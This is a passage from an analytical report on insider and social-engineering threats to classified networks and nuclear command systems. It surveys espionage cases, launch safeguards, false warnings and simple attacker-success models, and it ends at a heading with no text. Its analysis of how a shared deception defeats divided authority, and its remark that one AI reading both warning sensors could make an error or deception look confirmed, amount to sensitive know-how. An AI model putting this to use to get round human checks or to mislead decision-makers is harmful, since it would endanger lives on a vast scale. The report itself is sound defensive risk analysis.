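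Teixeira worked in computer support for the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he posted secrets to a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. His supervisors had noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need and had told him to stop, but he kept his access. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, after the documents spread to other sites, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

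These cases are good evidence of how much one person can take. But like other cases involving volunteers, they are poor evidence of what an outsider can achieve by persuasion.

One disputed part of the Snowden case did involve social engineering. In November 2013, Reuters cited anonymous sources in reporting that Snowden might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him their passwords by saying he needed them for his work as a system administrator. In an online Q&A two months later, Snowden denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. In February 2014, the NSA told Congress that one civilian employee had typed his password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, and that Snowden had captured it without the man's knowledge. The employee later resigned.

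The agency's account therefore supports the claim that one colleague was deceived, and Snowden disputes even that. If the Reuters report was right, the events it describes would be one of the clearest known cases of deception inside a classified network. Snowden would still have had advantages that no outside caller has, since he had a clearance, worked in the same building, and could believably ask for a login as part of his job.

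### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance, worked in the DIA's Insider Threat Division, where he should have learned how spies get caught. In March 2025, angry at the Trump administration, he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified documents. The FBI soon received a tip, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, and an undercover agent began writing to him.

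Laatsch sent pictures of his identity cards as proof, with his name and photograph blacked out, but investigators identified him from the details he left visible. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that cameras at the DIA then filmed him copying information onto a notepad, tearing off the pages and hiding them in his socks. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park, and the FBI collected it. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and a judge is due to sentence him in January 2027.

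Jareh Dalke tried something similar after working at the NSA for less than four weeks in 2022. He sent excerpts from three classified documents to someone working for the FBI whom he believed to be a Russian agent. He was sentenced to 262 months in prison, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former NSA employee from Colorado sentenced to 21+ years for attempted espionage*. Joseph Schmidt, a former army sergeant, offered secrets to China and was sentenced to four years, according to the U.S. Army's *Former JBLM Sergeant sentenced to four years in prison*. Both men are typical of the volunteers in Herbig's data whom the authorities intercepted.

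Abraham Lemma, an IT contractor for three parts of the US government, including the agency that runs its spy satellites, was much harder to stop. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) says that he used his administrator access to remove secrets from a secure facility. From 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, he sent Ethiopian officials dozens of documents and other items, some of them Top Secret. He hoped Ethiopia would use them to find and kill fighters in a regional conflict, and the FBI says Ethiopian officials did use his information in military operations. In November 2026 he pleaded guilty and agreed to a sentence between 10 and almost 22 years.

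In two other cases, someone approached the insider online. A supposed client of a consulting firm contacted Korbein Schultz, an army intelligence analyst, through a freelance work website soon after he got his Top Secret clearance. Over almost two years, Schultz sold the client dozens of sensitive military documents for about $42,000. According to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Former U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Sentenced for Selling Sensitive Military Information*, he was sentenced to 84 months for helping a person he believed had ties to the Chinese government.

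The other was David Slater, a retired army officer who worked as a civilian at U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. In 2022 he shared classified information about the war in Ukraine with someone on a foreign dating site who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman. In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced that he had pleaded guilty to conspiracy. The information came from briefings, and he is not known to have given anyone access to a command system.

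The Schultz and Slater cases show that a stranger can obtain secrets from someone with a high clearance without ever meeting them, but nobody knows how many other clearance holders ignored or reported similar messages.

### Approaches through LinkedIn

MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has published the best-known figures on how many people receive such messages. In 2021 it said that people using fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 Britons over five years on LinkedIn and similar sites. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. In November 2025 the service warned members of parliament about the LinkedIn profiles of two supposed recruiters, which it said were run on behalf of Chinese intelligence.

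MI5 did not say how many of the 20,000 targets replied or how many handed over anything secret. If one in 1,000 handed over secrets, that would be 20 people, but the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Many of the targets worked for businesses or universities, so 20,000 is also not a count of approaches to people with clearances.

Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to working for Chinese intelligence, advertised jobs at a fake consulting company. More than 400 people sent him their CVs. According to court papers, 90% of them were US military or government personnel with security clearances. Yeo also used LinkedIn to find people who were short of money or unhappy at work. Prosecutors described three Americans who gave him information or wrote reports for him, including an army officer at the Pentagon.

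The case shows that an intelligence service can cheaply collect a list of people with security clearances who are looking for extra work. Three out of 400, or less than 1%, isn't a success rate, because Yeo probably tried to recruit only a few of the applicants, and he didn't find all three Americans through the advertisement. The reports he paid for also may not have contained classified information.

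In 2017, a Chinese recruiter used LinkedIn to contact Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer with heavy debts. Mallory no longer had access to any classified network, so he could sell only what he had already taken or remembered. He sold classified documents that he had kept from his earlier career, and is now serving 20 years in prison.

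## Nuclear command systems: safeguards and record

Launching an American nuclear weapon takes several people, who need codes they don't have until an order reaches them, whereas an analyst can memorise a secret and betray it alone. But the US president can order a nuclear attack without anybody else's agreement.

### How an American order works

The Congressional Research Service has outlined how a US president would order a nuclear attack. If sensors detect a possible attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the threat and explain the options. The president can pick a prepared plan from the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by, or ask for a new plan if there is time. The president can also order a nuclear attack when nobody has attacked the United States.

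Officers must then confirm that the order comes from the president, who identifies himself with codes that are reportedly on a card he always carries. Strategic Command passes the order to the forces that will carry it out. Military leaders can give advice, and they are required to obey only legal orders. But the research service expects doubts about legality to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

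Authentication establishes who gave the order. It can't establish whether the president had good reasons for giving it.

Below the president, authority is much more divided. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, explains that the crews of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers all need a code from outside to use their weapons. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) says that for land-based missiles, four officers in two separate launch centres must each decide to go ahead, and any other centre in their squadron can send a command to stop them. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) adds that launch crews don't have all the codes for their missiles.

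Some weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching them without the right code. Modern warheads contain another switch that opens only when it receives a unique pattern of electrical pulses. The warhead doesn't store the pattern, so a person has to enter it, and a wrong pattern makes the switch lock up.

The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, including for maintenance. At least two certified people must be present, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

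These safeguards used to be weaker. When Abrams wrote in 1991, the US Navy had no coded locks on its submarine missiles, so a captain and several officers acting together could physically have launched them without permission. The Pentagon's handbook now lists an outside code for submarines too.

### Screening the people

The personnel reliability program covers everyone who handles American nuclear weapons or can get close to them without an escort. Candidates go through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of their personnel files and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating those admitted and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard. Abrams published the Pentagon's yearly figures for the program.

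| Year | People in the program | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1980 | 114,028 | 5,327 | 4.7% |
| 1985 | 101,598 | 3,293 | 3.2% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Drug abuse was the most common reason for removal between 1975 and 1990, at 30%, and alcohol abuse accounted for 11%. Other reasons included criminal convictions, negligence, poor motivation and mental or character problems. Abrams attributes most of the decline to drug testing, which the military introduced in 1981 along with a zero-tolerance policy.

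The removal rate is thousands of times higher than the rate of known spying among people with clearances, because the program looks for problems far more common than spying. The high rate could mean that supervisors were paying attention, or that the first screening let in many unsuitable people. The program removed 1,900 people during 1990. Abrams concluded that at least that many unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the number at work on a given day depends on how long supervisors took to notice each problem and how many people they never caught.

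### Other nuclear states

Much less is public about other countries. Abrams reported in 1991 that the Soviet Union had electronic locks on its strategic weapons and that France apparently had locks too, while Britain and China had none. France re-examined its nuclear staff twice a year, but Britain did only its normal checks on military recruits. China kept its warheads off its missiles, and a crew would have needed two hours to launch.

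Those descriptions are 35 years old, and at least one of them may no longer be accurate. South Asian Voices (2026) discusses reports that India and China have begun deploying warheads in peacetime, including an estimate that China has deployed 34. Storing warheads separately forces anyone planning an unauthorised launch to involve more people and take more time. A country that stops storing them this way has to rely more on its locks and crews.

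The prime minister heads one of the two layers of India's Nuclear Command Authority. Ramana and Borja (2019), in *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India*, argue that rivalry between civilian officials and the military has shaped the system. In a separate article, Borja and Ramana note that few details of its structure are public, despite a long debate about it. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks its leadership. Good evidence about American safeguards therefore does not generalize to all nuclear weapons.

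### Eighty years without an unauthorised launch

There is no publicly known case of an unauthorised nuclear launch in any country since 1945. This record is probably complete because governments would find it very hard to hide a nuclear explosion, even though they can hide a spy for decades.

The clean record also gives only limited reassurance about the risk of an unauthorised launch. Suppose the chance of one is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *N* years without one is then (1 − *p*)^*N*. The largest *p* that would give a clean record at least 5% of the time is about 3/*N*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 80 clean years, it comes to 3/80, or 3.75% a year.

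The record therefore can't rule out a rate of almost 4% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, the chance of at least one unauthorised launch in the next ten years would be about 32%. This is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true rate could easily be a thousand times lower, and we can't tell from the record alone.

Counting countries separately doesn't help much. The nine nuclear states have had their weapons for roughly 500 years combined, which lowers the ceiling to 0.6% a year for each country. But across all nine, the ceiling is about 5% a year.

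The assumption of a constant rate is also wrong. American weapons had fewer locks in the 1950s than they do now, so a clean record from that period is mildly encouraging about the present safeguards. But newer nuclear states have had less time to find their mistakes.

A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how many people have tried. The next table applies the same reasoning to attempts instead of years.

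| Serious attempts, all of which failed | Highest success rate per attempt that the record allows |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

There may have been almost no serious attempts to launch an American nuclear weapon without authorization. Foreign governments have worked hard to steal American nuclear secrets, and hackers have phished nuclear laboratories, but neither was trying to launch a weapon. Moscow had no obvious reason to want an American missile launched, since it would probably have landed on Soviet territory. Terrorists might have wanted a launch, but *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019) cites research suggesting that the difficulty of recruiting insiders at nuclear facilities deterred them. If so, the safeguards partly explain the lack of attempts, but the record provides little evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who was not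 deterred.

### Spies with nuclear jobs

John Walker, a US Navy specialist then working in submarine communications, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered to sell cipher keys, the changing settings used to encode and decode messages. After he left the navy, he kept supplying them through a friend who still had access. He also recruited his brother and his son, but his daughter, who was in the army, refused. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

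Walker's keys let the Soviet Union read a great many American naval messages, which could have helped it find and sink American ships in a war. But there is no public evidence that Moscow ever used the keys to pass off a false nuclear order as a real one.

Christopher Cooke, the deputy commander of a Titan missile crew, began phoning and visiting the Soviet embassy in late 1980 to offer information. The Defense Human Resources Activity, a Pentagon personnel agency, records that he approached the Soviets on his own initiative and that what he gave them seriously compromised American missile capabilities. The air force reportedly had to change the missiles' targets and codes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *No spy charge to be filed in missile data transfer* (1981). Cooke may have wanted to gain the Soviets' trust for academic research, though nobody fully established his motives.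 He had applied at least twice to work for the CIA.

In its investigation, the air force cared most about learning what Cooke had given away, and its lawyers and investigators misunderstood each other about what they could offer him. They told his lawyer that he would not face prosecution if he disclosed everything and passed a lie-detector test. In *Cooke v. Orser*, Judge Fletcher of the U.S. Court of Military Appeals criticised the command's chief lawyer for making promises his commander had not authorised. The court ordered Cooke's release in February 1982, and he resigned from the air force.

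Defense Human Resources Activity lists three other people in sensitive weapons jobs who contacted Soviet officials on their own initiative in 1981 and 1982: a sailor on a missile submarine, a marine who guarded an undersea weapons site in Alaska, and a navy intelligence specialist who worked on plans for nuclear strikes. The specialist wrote one letter and made four phone calls to the Soviet embassy, offering parts of the American nuclear war plan. None of the three is known to have handed over anything classified.

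Walker, Cooke and these three all volunteered, and Walker recruited relatives and a friend, so the cases provide little evidence about whether a stranger could persuade a loyal missile officer.

### Violence, a lost shipment and cheating

Within a year, several people certified under the reliability program at Bangor, a submarine base in Washington State, committed acts of extreme violence. In January 1989 a young marine shot himself while guarding a weapons facility. That July a technician on a missile submarine murdered an elderly couple, and in January 1990 a technician on another submarine shot and killed three people and then himself. Both technicians would have had a role in any launch of their submarines' nuclear missiles. In August 1989 police arrested a reserve officer who had commanded a submarine group at the base, after he stabbed two people to death.

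Recent reviews had found nothing wrong with any of them. But the marine had been talking about suicide for weeks, and the last technician's colleagues knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin. Nobody told his superiors. Abrams picked Bangor because of this cluster, so three or four cases among the base's 1,024 certified staff don't establish a typical yearly rate.

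On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, thinking they carried dummies. The crew flew them to Louisiana the next day. Staff at several stages should have checked the missiles but either didn't or checked the wrong ones. No one noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

In January 2014 the air force discovered that missile officers at Malmstrom, a base in Montana, had been sharing answers to a monthly test. It suspended 92 of them, about half of the base's launch officers. Investigators found the cheating during a drug inquiry rather than through a colleague's report.

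| Case | What failed | What still stood in the way of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Walker ring, 1967–1985 | Vetting, and monitoring of who copied the keys | Separate authentication of nuclear orders |
| Cooke, 1980–1981 | Vetting | Other officers, and codes that the air force could change |
| Bangor, 1989–1990 | Screening, and reporting by colleagues | The need for several people to act together |
| Minot, 2007 | Repeated checks by the people handling the weapons | Locks and codes, as nobody had armed the warheads |
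| Malmstrom, 2014 | Supervision, and reporting by colleagues | Codes from outside, and officers in other launch centres |

None of these people is known to have tried to launch a weapon, so the safeguards in the last column were not really tested. Still, the cases fit the reason for dividing authority. Screening failed repeatedly over nearly five decades, and each time at least one barrier remained that didn't depend on that person being honest or sane.

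Minot and Malmstrom are more worrying than the spies in one respect, because they suggest that people who share authority don't always judge independently. At Minot, each group seems to have assumed that another had checked. At Malmstrom, officers who were supposed to hold each other to the rules helped each other break them. Suppose an impostor's false order would fool any given officer 1% of the time. If four officers decide independently, the chance of fooling all four is one in 100 million. If they all react to the same lie in the same way, it is one in 100. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody has measured it.

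### Misleading the people who hold control

To steal control of American nuclear weapons, an attacker would have to get past the locks, the codes and several officers. An attacker could avoid all of these safeguards by deceiving the president into believing that an attack was under way, because any launch order that followed would be genuine and the system is designed to carry out genuine orders.

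Time pressure makes such a deception easier. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around 30 minutes, and those from submarines close to the coast in perhaps half that time. By some estimates, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Fraudulent callers often have to invent an emergency to stop their victims from thinking, but a decision about a nuclear launch would already be urgent.

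Three false warnings show how people have caught such errors. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. The alert ended within minutes, though some fighter aircraft had already taken off.

On 3 June 1980, a screen at an American command post showed incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber pilots were told to start their engines, and crews prepared land-based missiles for launch. Borja writes that people became suspicious because the missile count kept jumping, with no clear pattern of attack. A conference of officers dismissed the warning, and an investigation later traced it to a faulty computer chip.

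On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five missiles coming from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real American attack would involve far more than five, and he didn't trust the new system. He reported a malfunction before ground radars could have shown whether missiles were coming. Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false alarm.

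In 1979 a second source of information showed that the warning was false. In 1980 and 1983 the warnings also looked wrong to experienced people. Petrov's case, in 1983, is the least reassuring because so much depended on one man's doubts, although if he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

These false warnings were accidents, which are probably easier to spot than deliberate deception. A faulty chip produces random numbers, whereas a competent deceiver would show officers an attack that looked like the one they had trained for. There are also only three cases, and by the same arithmetic as before, stopping all three is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Including other false alarms would lower that ceiling, but the record may be biased toward successes, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to record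 it.

The United States now requires its warning system to compare two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes this as the basis for the assessment that the president and military leaders receive. A deceiver would need to fool both sources in a consistent way, or influence the president without going through the sensors.

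Warning crews get a lot of practice at dismissing false signals. According to figures Borja cites, one American satellite system detects about 8,000 events a year, of which only 200 are missile launches. The crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report each event to higher command. This practice may make them good at recognising ordinary errors, but it could also make them slower to believe that an attack is real.

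Specialists disagree about how dangerous the time pressure is. Some want the United States to give up the option of launching before enemy missiles land, so that leaders have time to wait for better information. Borja also favours ending the policy, arguing that it leaves too little room for computer errors. Others reply that a president can already choose to wait, and would be unlikely to treat an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This second view relies on the president's judgement, which a deceiver would try to influence.

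### How specialists judge the safeguards

Schouten thinks the chance of a nuclear disaster caused by an insider is low but probably rising. He points to political extremism, low morale and the 2015 theft of security-clearance files on about 21.5 million Americans, which could help a foreign intelligence service find people to recruit or blackmail. These are plausible reasons for concern, but he offers no measured rate, and most of the evidence he reviews comes from other industries or from espionage in general.

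Schouten's strongest point is that managers or co-workers had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of the 49 computer sabotage cases in one study. Such behaviour is also common among people who do no harm, as are the warning signs for spying. But the Bangor cases closely fit the study's pattern and suggest that the program would have worked better if people had been more willing to report each other. Schouten adds that not every nuclear state uses the American screening model, and that employees in authoritarian countries may be especially reluctant to tell a supervisor about a colleague in distress.

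*Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (Lin, 2021) is mainly about computers. Lin reports that many senior officers consider the threat of hacking to the present command system "fairly minimal". He attributes this view to the system's isolation, since much of it consists of old, hardwired links between fixed points, with few connections to other networks. He also observes that the system "has not failed catastrophically", a record any replacement would initially lack, and that engineers have had decades to fix its problems.

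Borja is more sceptical about the old equipment. She argues that age doesn't make a computer secure, and that the 2008 infection of the Pentagon's classified networks and the Stuxnet attack showed the limits of air gaps. On 23 October 2010, launch crews at a base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for almost an hour because someone had not properly seated a circuit card. Investigators had recommended changes after a similar fault in 1998, but the air force never fully made them.

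Lin and Borja disagree less than they seem to. Lin credits the system's isolation rather than its age, and Borja accepts that several layers of security protect the missiles. She doesn't think any single weakness she describes would let an attacker retarget and launch a missile, though an insider's help would greatly reduce the barriers. Neither had access to classified tests, so they could judge how the system is organised but not how it would perform against a determined attacker.

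Lin also considers what happens when leaders themselves absorb false information. Political leaders increasingly read social media directly, without waiting for analysts to check it, and people under stress tend to make quick, intuitive decisions. In a nuclear crisis, a false story could therefore affect the president's choice without anyone hacking the command system.

### Modernisation and AI

The United States is now replacing much of this system. The plans include new warning satellites, communications satellites and airborne command posts. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that the command system consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of maintaining and modernising it at $154 billion from 2025 to 2034.

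The new equipment will probably be easier to use and harder to secure. Lin expects it to have more complex software and more connections with conventional forces, which would weaken the isolation that has protected the old system. He recommends running the old and new equipment side by side for a long time to compare their results. He also wants designers to start from the few functions nuclear command really needs, and people to remain able to do a minimum set of tasks by hand. These measures would cost more and take longer, and he notes that military buyers usually prefer extra features to extra security.

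Congress shares some of these concerns. The law already requires a yearly assessment of how well the command system would cope with cyberattacks, and Congress has added a requirement for defences based on actual threats. It also ordered an independent review of the risk that a cyberattack or other failure could lead to unauthorised or accidental nuclear use.

American policy on AI is to keep a "human in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration adopted this wording in 2022, and a Trump administration representative repeated it at the Conference on Disarmament in October 2025, according to *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The defence act for 2025 adds that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that confirm a message comes from the command authorities.

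The policy still leaves room for AI to influence decisions. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. A human who has to approve every order can stop a machine from launching weapons by itself, but will find it harder to notice that the machine has misread the warning data or left out an important option, especially with less than ten minutes to decide. Comparing radar with infrared would also be a weaker safeguard if the same AI interpreted both, since a single error or deception could make the two sources agree.

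## Comparing the cases: which rates carry over

The cases so far are hard to compare because each has its own measure of success, from a click on a link to the death of an agent. The table lists the main cases side by side. "Protected system" means whatever the organisation guards most closely, such as a classified network or an isolated plant.

| Case | Person approached | Success per approach | Foothold | Protected system reached | Effect | Time | Type |
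|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company test, 2019–20 | 14,733 employees | 4.1% took a dangerous action | Simulated | Not tested | None | 15 months | Deceived |
| Oak Ridge, 2007 | Laboratory staff | 1.0% of messages | Yes | No | Visitors' personal data exposed | Weeks | Deceived |
| Oak Ridge, 2011 | About 530 staff | 10.8% clicked, 0.4% infected | Yes | No | Some data lost, lab offline | 8 days to shutdown | Deceived |
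| Nuclear regulator | About 215 staff | 5.6% clicked | Unclear | None reported | Unknown | Unknown | Deceived |
| Joint Staff, 2015 | 4 staff | 1 of 4 | Yes | No | Unclassified email shut down | Under an hour to take control | Deceived |
| Signal campaign, 2026 | Officials and others | Unknown | Private accounts | None reported | Messages and contacts copied | Months | Deceived |
| Pentagon worm, 2008 | Nobody, as far as is known | None | Yes | Yes | Long clean-up, no confirmed leak | Nearly 14 months to remove | Unwitting carrier |
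| Stuxnet, 2007 | An engineer, reportedly | Unknown | Yes | Yes | 1,000 to 2,000 centrifuges destroyed | About 3 years | Reported recruit |
| Slater, 2022 | A Strategic Command civilian | Unknown | None | No, but he disclosed secrets from briefings | Secrets about the war in Ukraine disclosed | Under a year | Deceived about who was asking |
| Montes, 1984–2001 | A graduate student | Unknown | Her later job | Yes | Undercover officers exposed | 17 years | Recruit |
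| Ames, 1985–94 | Nobody | None | His job | Yes | At least ten agents executed | Almost 9 years | Volunteer |

We can't calculate from any of these cases how often deception gets an outsider into a hardened target. The attackers are not known to have got beyond unclassified systems in any case where we know the success rate. When someone did reach a protected system, either nobody had approached that person or we don't know how many other approaches failed. Any estimate therefore has to combine separate pieces of evidence.

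The 2011 attack on Oak Ridge provides a little evidence about the role of isolation. The lab runs a particle accelerator whose control network was connected to the rest of the lab by a single link through a firewall. Hartman writes in *Protecting Accelerator Control Systems in the Face of Sophisticated Cyber Attacks* that one deceived employee had enough privileges for the malware to spread to other machines. Staff detected the intrusion after four days, cut the accelerator's connection soon afterwards, and kept the accelerator running normally while the lab was offline until 1 May. But the attackers probably weren't interested in the accelerator. The separation also made staff more inclined to move data on removable drives, which is how malware usually gets into isolated networks.

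### Choosing a comparison group

A base rate depends on which past events one counts, which statisticians call the reference class problem. A fraudulent call to a missile officer can be counted as an approach to an employee, an approach to a soldier or an attempt on a nuclear weapon. The success rate seems to be around 5% for employees and, if the West Point cadets are typical, 80% for soldiers. There is no rate for attempts on nuclear weapons, because nobody knows of any serious ones.

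A rate from ordinary companies should carry over to a hardened target if the factors that determine it are similar in both places. Whether someone clicks depends mostly on the message, the warnings around it and the reader's habits, which are much the same in a laboratory's ordinary inbox as in a company's. Per-approach rates for phishing therefore carry over to the unclassified email of sensitive institutions, and the rates at Oak Ridge and the nuclear regulator support this. What happens after the click depends on isolation, divided authority and monitoring, so companies that lack those protections are the wrong comparison for that step.

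Per-organisation rates carry over worst. They depend on how many people the attacker can try and what the attacker will settle for, and both differ greatly between a ransomware gang and a government that wants one particular system. The per-person rate for spying already comes from people with clearances, so it doesn't have to be carried over from companies. But it covers deliberate betrayal, so it can't be used to estimate how often people are deceived.

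Small cases add very little to the evidence from the group we start with. Suppose we treat the company experiments as worth 100 earlier messages, eight of which succeeded. Adding the Joint Staff's one success in four gives 9 out of 104, or 8.7%, far below the 25% from that case alone. Now suppose we start with a group that has a success rate of 0.1% and give it the same weight. The same four emails bring the estimate to 1.1%. The choice of starting group makes an eightfold difference, and four emails are too few to show which choice is right. For attacks on nuclear command systems, there are no known attempts to add, so the estimate depends entirely on the starting group.

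### Many attempts

The formula for the chance that an agency employs at least one spy also works for repeated approaches. If *n* independent approaches each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 5% success rate and 100 approaches, the chance is 99.4%.

A much lower rate can be enough for a patient attacker. At Oak Ridge in 2011, the link infected the machines of only two of about 530 recipients. At that rate, 530 emails have about an 86% chance of infecting at least one machine. The attackers could also have emailed more people, because 530 was only about a tenth of the staff, according to Softpedia's *IE 0 Day Exploited to Infect Oak Ridge National Laboratory Computers*.

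Approaches are "independent" if the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the next. The phishing experiments can be used to check this because they measured both the success rate per email and the share of people who fell for at least one.

| Study | Rate per email | Emails per person | Formula's prediction | Actual share who fell at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lain and colleagues, clicks | 5.7% | 8 | 37% | 32% |
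| Lain and colleagues, dangerous actions | 4.1% | 8 | 29% | 25% |
| Tóth and colleagues, unsafe actions | 5.1% | About 10 | 41% | 35.5% |
| UC San Diego Health, clicks | About 13% | About 8 | 67% | 56% |

The formula predicts too many victims every time, because some people fall for phishing repeatedly and others never do. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, 20% of those who clicked on one test email clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. An attacker therefore gains less by writing ten times to one person than by writing once to each of ten people. The errors in the table are modest, though, and the formula is a fair guide for ordinary phishing.

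The outcomes of approaches to different people can also be linked, usually because they all use the same lure. Suppose half of an attacker's lures fool 10% of readers and the other half fool nobody. The average is still 5%, but if the attacker picks one lure at random and sends it to 100 people, the chance of any success is only 50%. Sending five different lures to 20 people each would raise that chance to about 94%. This may be why the attackers at Oak Ridge in 2007 used seven versions of their email.

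### When somebody reports the attempt

Repeated attempts also give the target more chances to notice. Suppose the attacker approaches one person at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability *s*, or leads to a report with probability *r*, or has no effect, in which case the attacker tries someone else. If a report ends the campaign, the chance that success comes first is

*s* + (1 − *s* − *r*)*s* + (1 − *s* − *r*)²*s* + …

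which adds up to *s*/(*s* + *r*). If *s* and *r* are both 0.05, the attacker wins half the time. If *s* is 0.001 and *r* is 0.2, the attacker wins only 0.5% of the time. Without any reports, an attacker with the same *s* of 0.001 would have a 99% chance of succeeding within 5,000 attempts.

In Lain and colleagues' experiment, employees took a dangerous action on 4.1% of emails and reported 9.4%, which would give the attacker a 31% chance of success. Employees who used computers all day for varied work reported 22% of their emails, so an *r* of 0.2 is realistic for office staff. The reporting rate also depends on the message, since the most reported email drew about three times as many reports as the least reported one. No comparable evidence supports an *s* of 0.001, which is only a guess at how rarely an attacker might succeed with well-protected people.

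The formula overestimates defenders' chances in one respect, because real attackers can email everyone at once. A hundred simultaneous emails will probably fool somebody before anyone can act on the first report. This is a serious problem for a company if the attacker needs only an hour inside. An attacker who needs months inside a hardened target is worse off, because defenders will know from the report to look for an intruder.

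A report also ends a campaign only if somebody acts on it. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how, in 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got into Y-12, an American site that stores enough weapons-grade uranium for thousands of bombs. They crossed four fences and set off several alarms, but nobody checked until they had been hammering on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months. If defenders act on only one report in ten, an *r* of 0.2 becomes 0.02, and the attacker's chance in the harder case rises from 0.5% to almost 5%.

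False alarms don't have to overwhelm defenders. At the company Lain and colleagues partnered with, staff reported 7,191 real emails over 15 months, about half of them harmless. Software sorted most of these, so people had to make only about 1.5 decisions a day.

### Divided authority and shared deception

Requiring a second person's approval protects much less if the same doctored screen or trusted superior can convince both people. Suppose a false instruction would fool each of them with probability *p* = 1%, and let *c* be the share of cases in which the second person simply reacts as the first does. If they decide independently in the remaining cases, the chance of fooling both is *cp* + (1 − *c*)*p*².

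| Share of cases in which they react as one | Chance of fooling both |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% |

A small amount of dependence removes most of the benefit. If the two officers react identically in only 10% of cases, an attacker's chance of success is already 11 times the independent figure. Adding more officers hardly helps, because with four officers and the same *c* the chance is still 0.10%. Giving the two officers separate sources of information would help more, because one lie would be less likely to reach both.

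In 2004, thieves got round a two-person rule at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. As Bunn and Sagan recount, the thieves came to the managers' homes dressed as policemen, took both families hostage and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Both managers were presumably honest, so a background check would have found nothing wrong with either.

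Insiders also work together by choice. In one database of crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10% involved several insiders. Two insiders who turned to crime independently would almost never do so in the same place at the same time, so this figure is strong evidence of dependence. But it is a share of known crimes, so it can't be used as the value of *c*. Nuclear security experts seem to underrate the danger of insiders working together. In a survey covering most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most respondents agreed that a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none said so of a group.

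In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when a single cause defeats several safeguards. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied the idea to guards at nuclear sites and argued that adding guards could make a site less secure. When there are more guards, each can also come to rely on the others, and managers can take more risks because they feel safer. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects in a simplified security system, and the results supported two of them, including common-mode failure.

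Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the size of such effects matters more than their existence. In Sagan's example of guards relying on each other, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards provide no protection. Bunn instead assumed that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, in which case six guards provide about 91% protection. He found no public data to show which version is closer to the truth. He also pointed out that a bigger force has enough people for a two-person rule, and that the guards of Russia's nuclear weapons work under a three-person rule.

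The same gap in the data affects the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, so multiplying the officers' individual chances assumes, without evidence, that those chances are independent.

### One chain for a company and one for a hardened target

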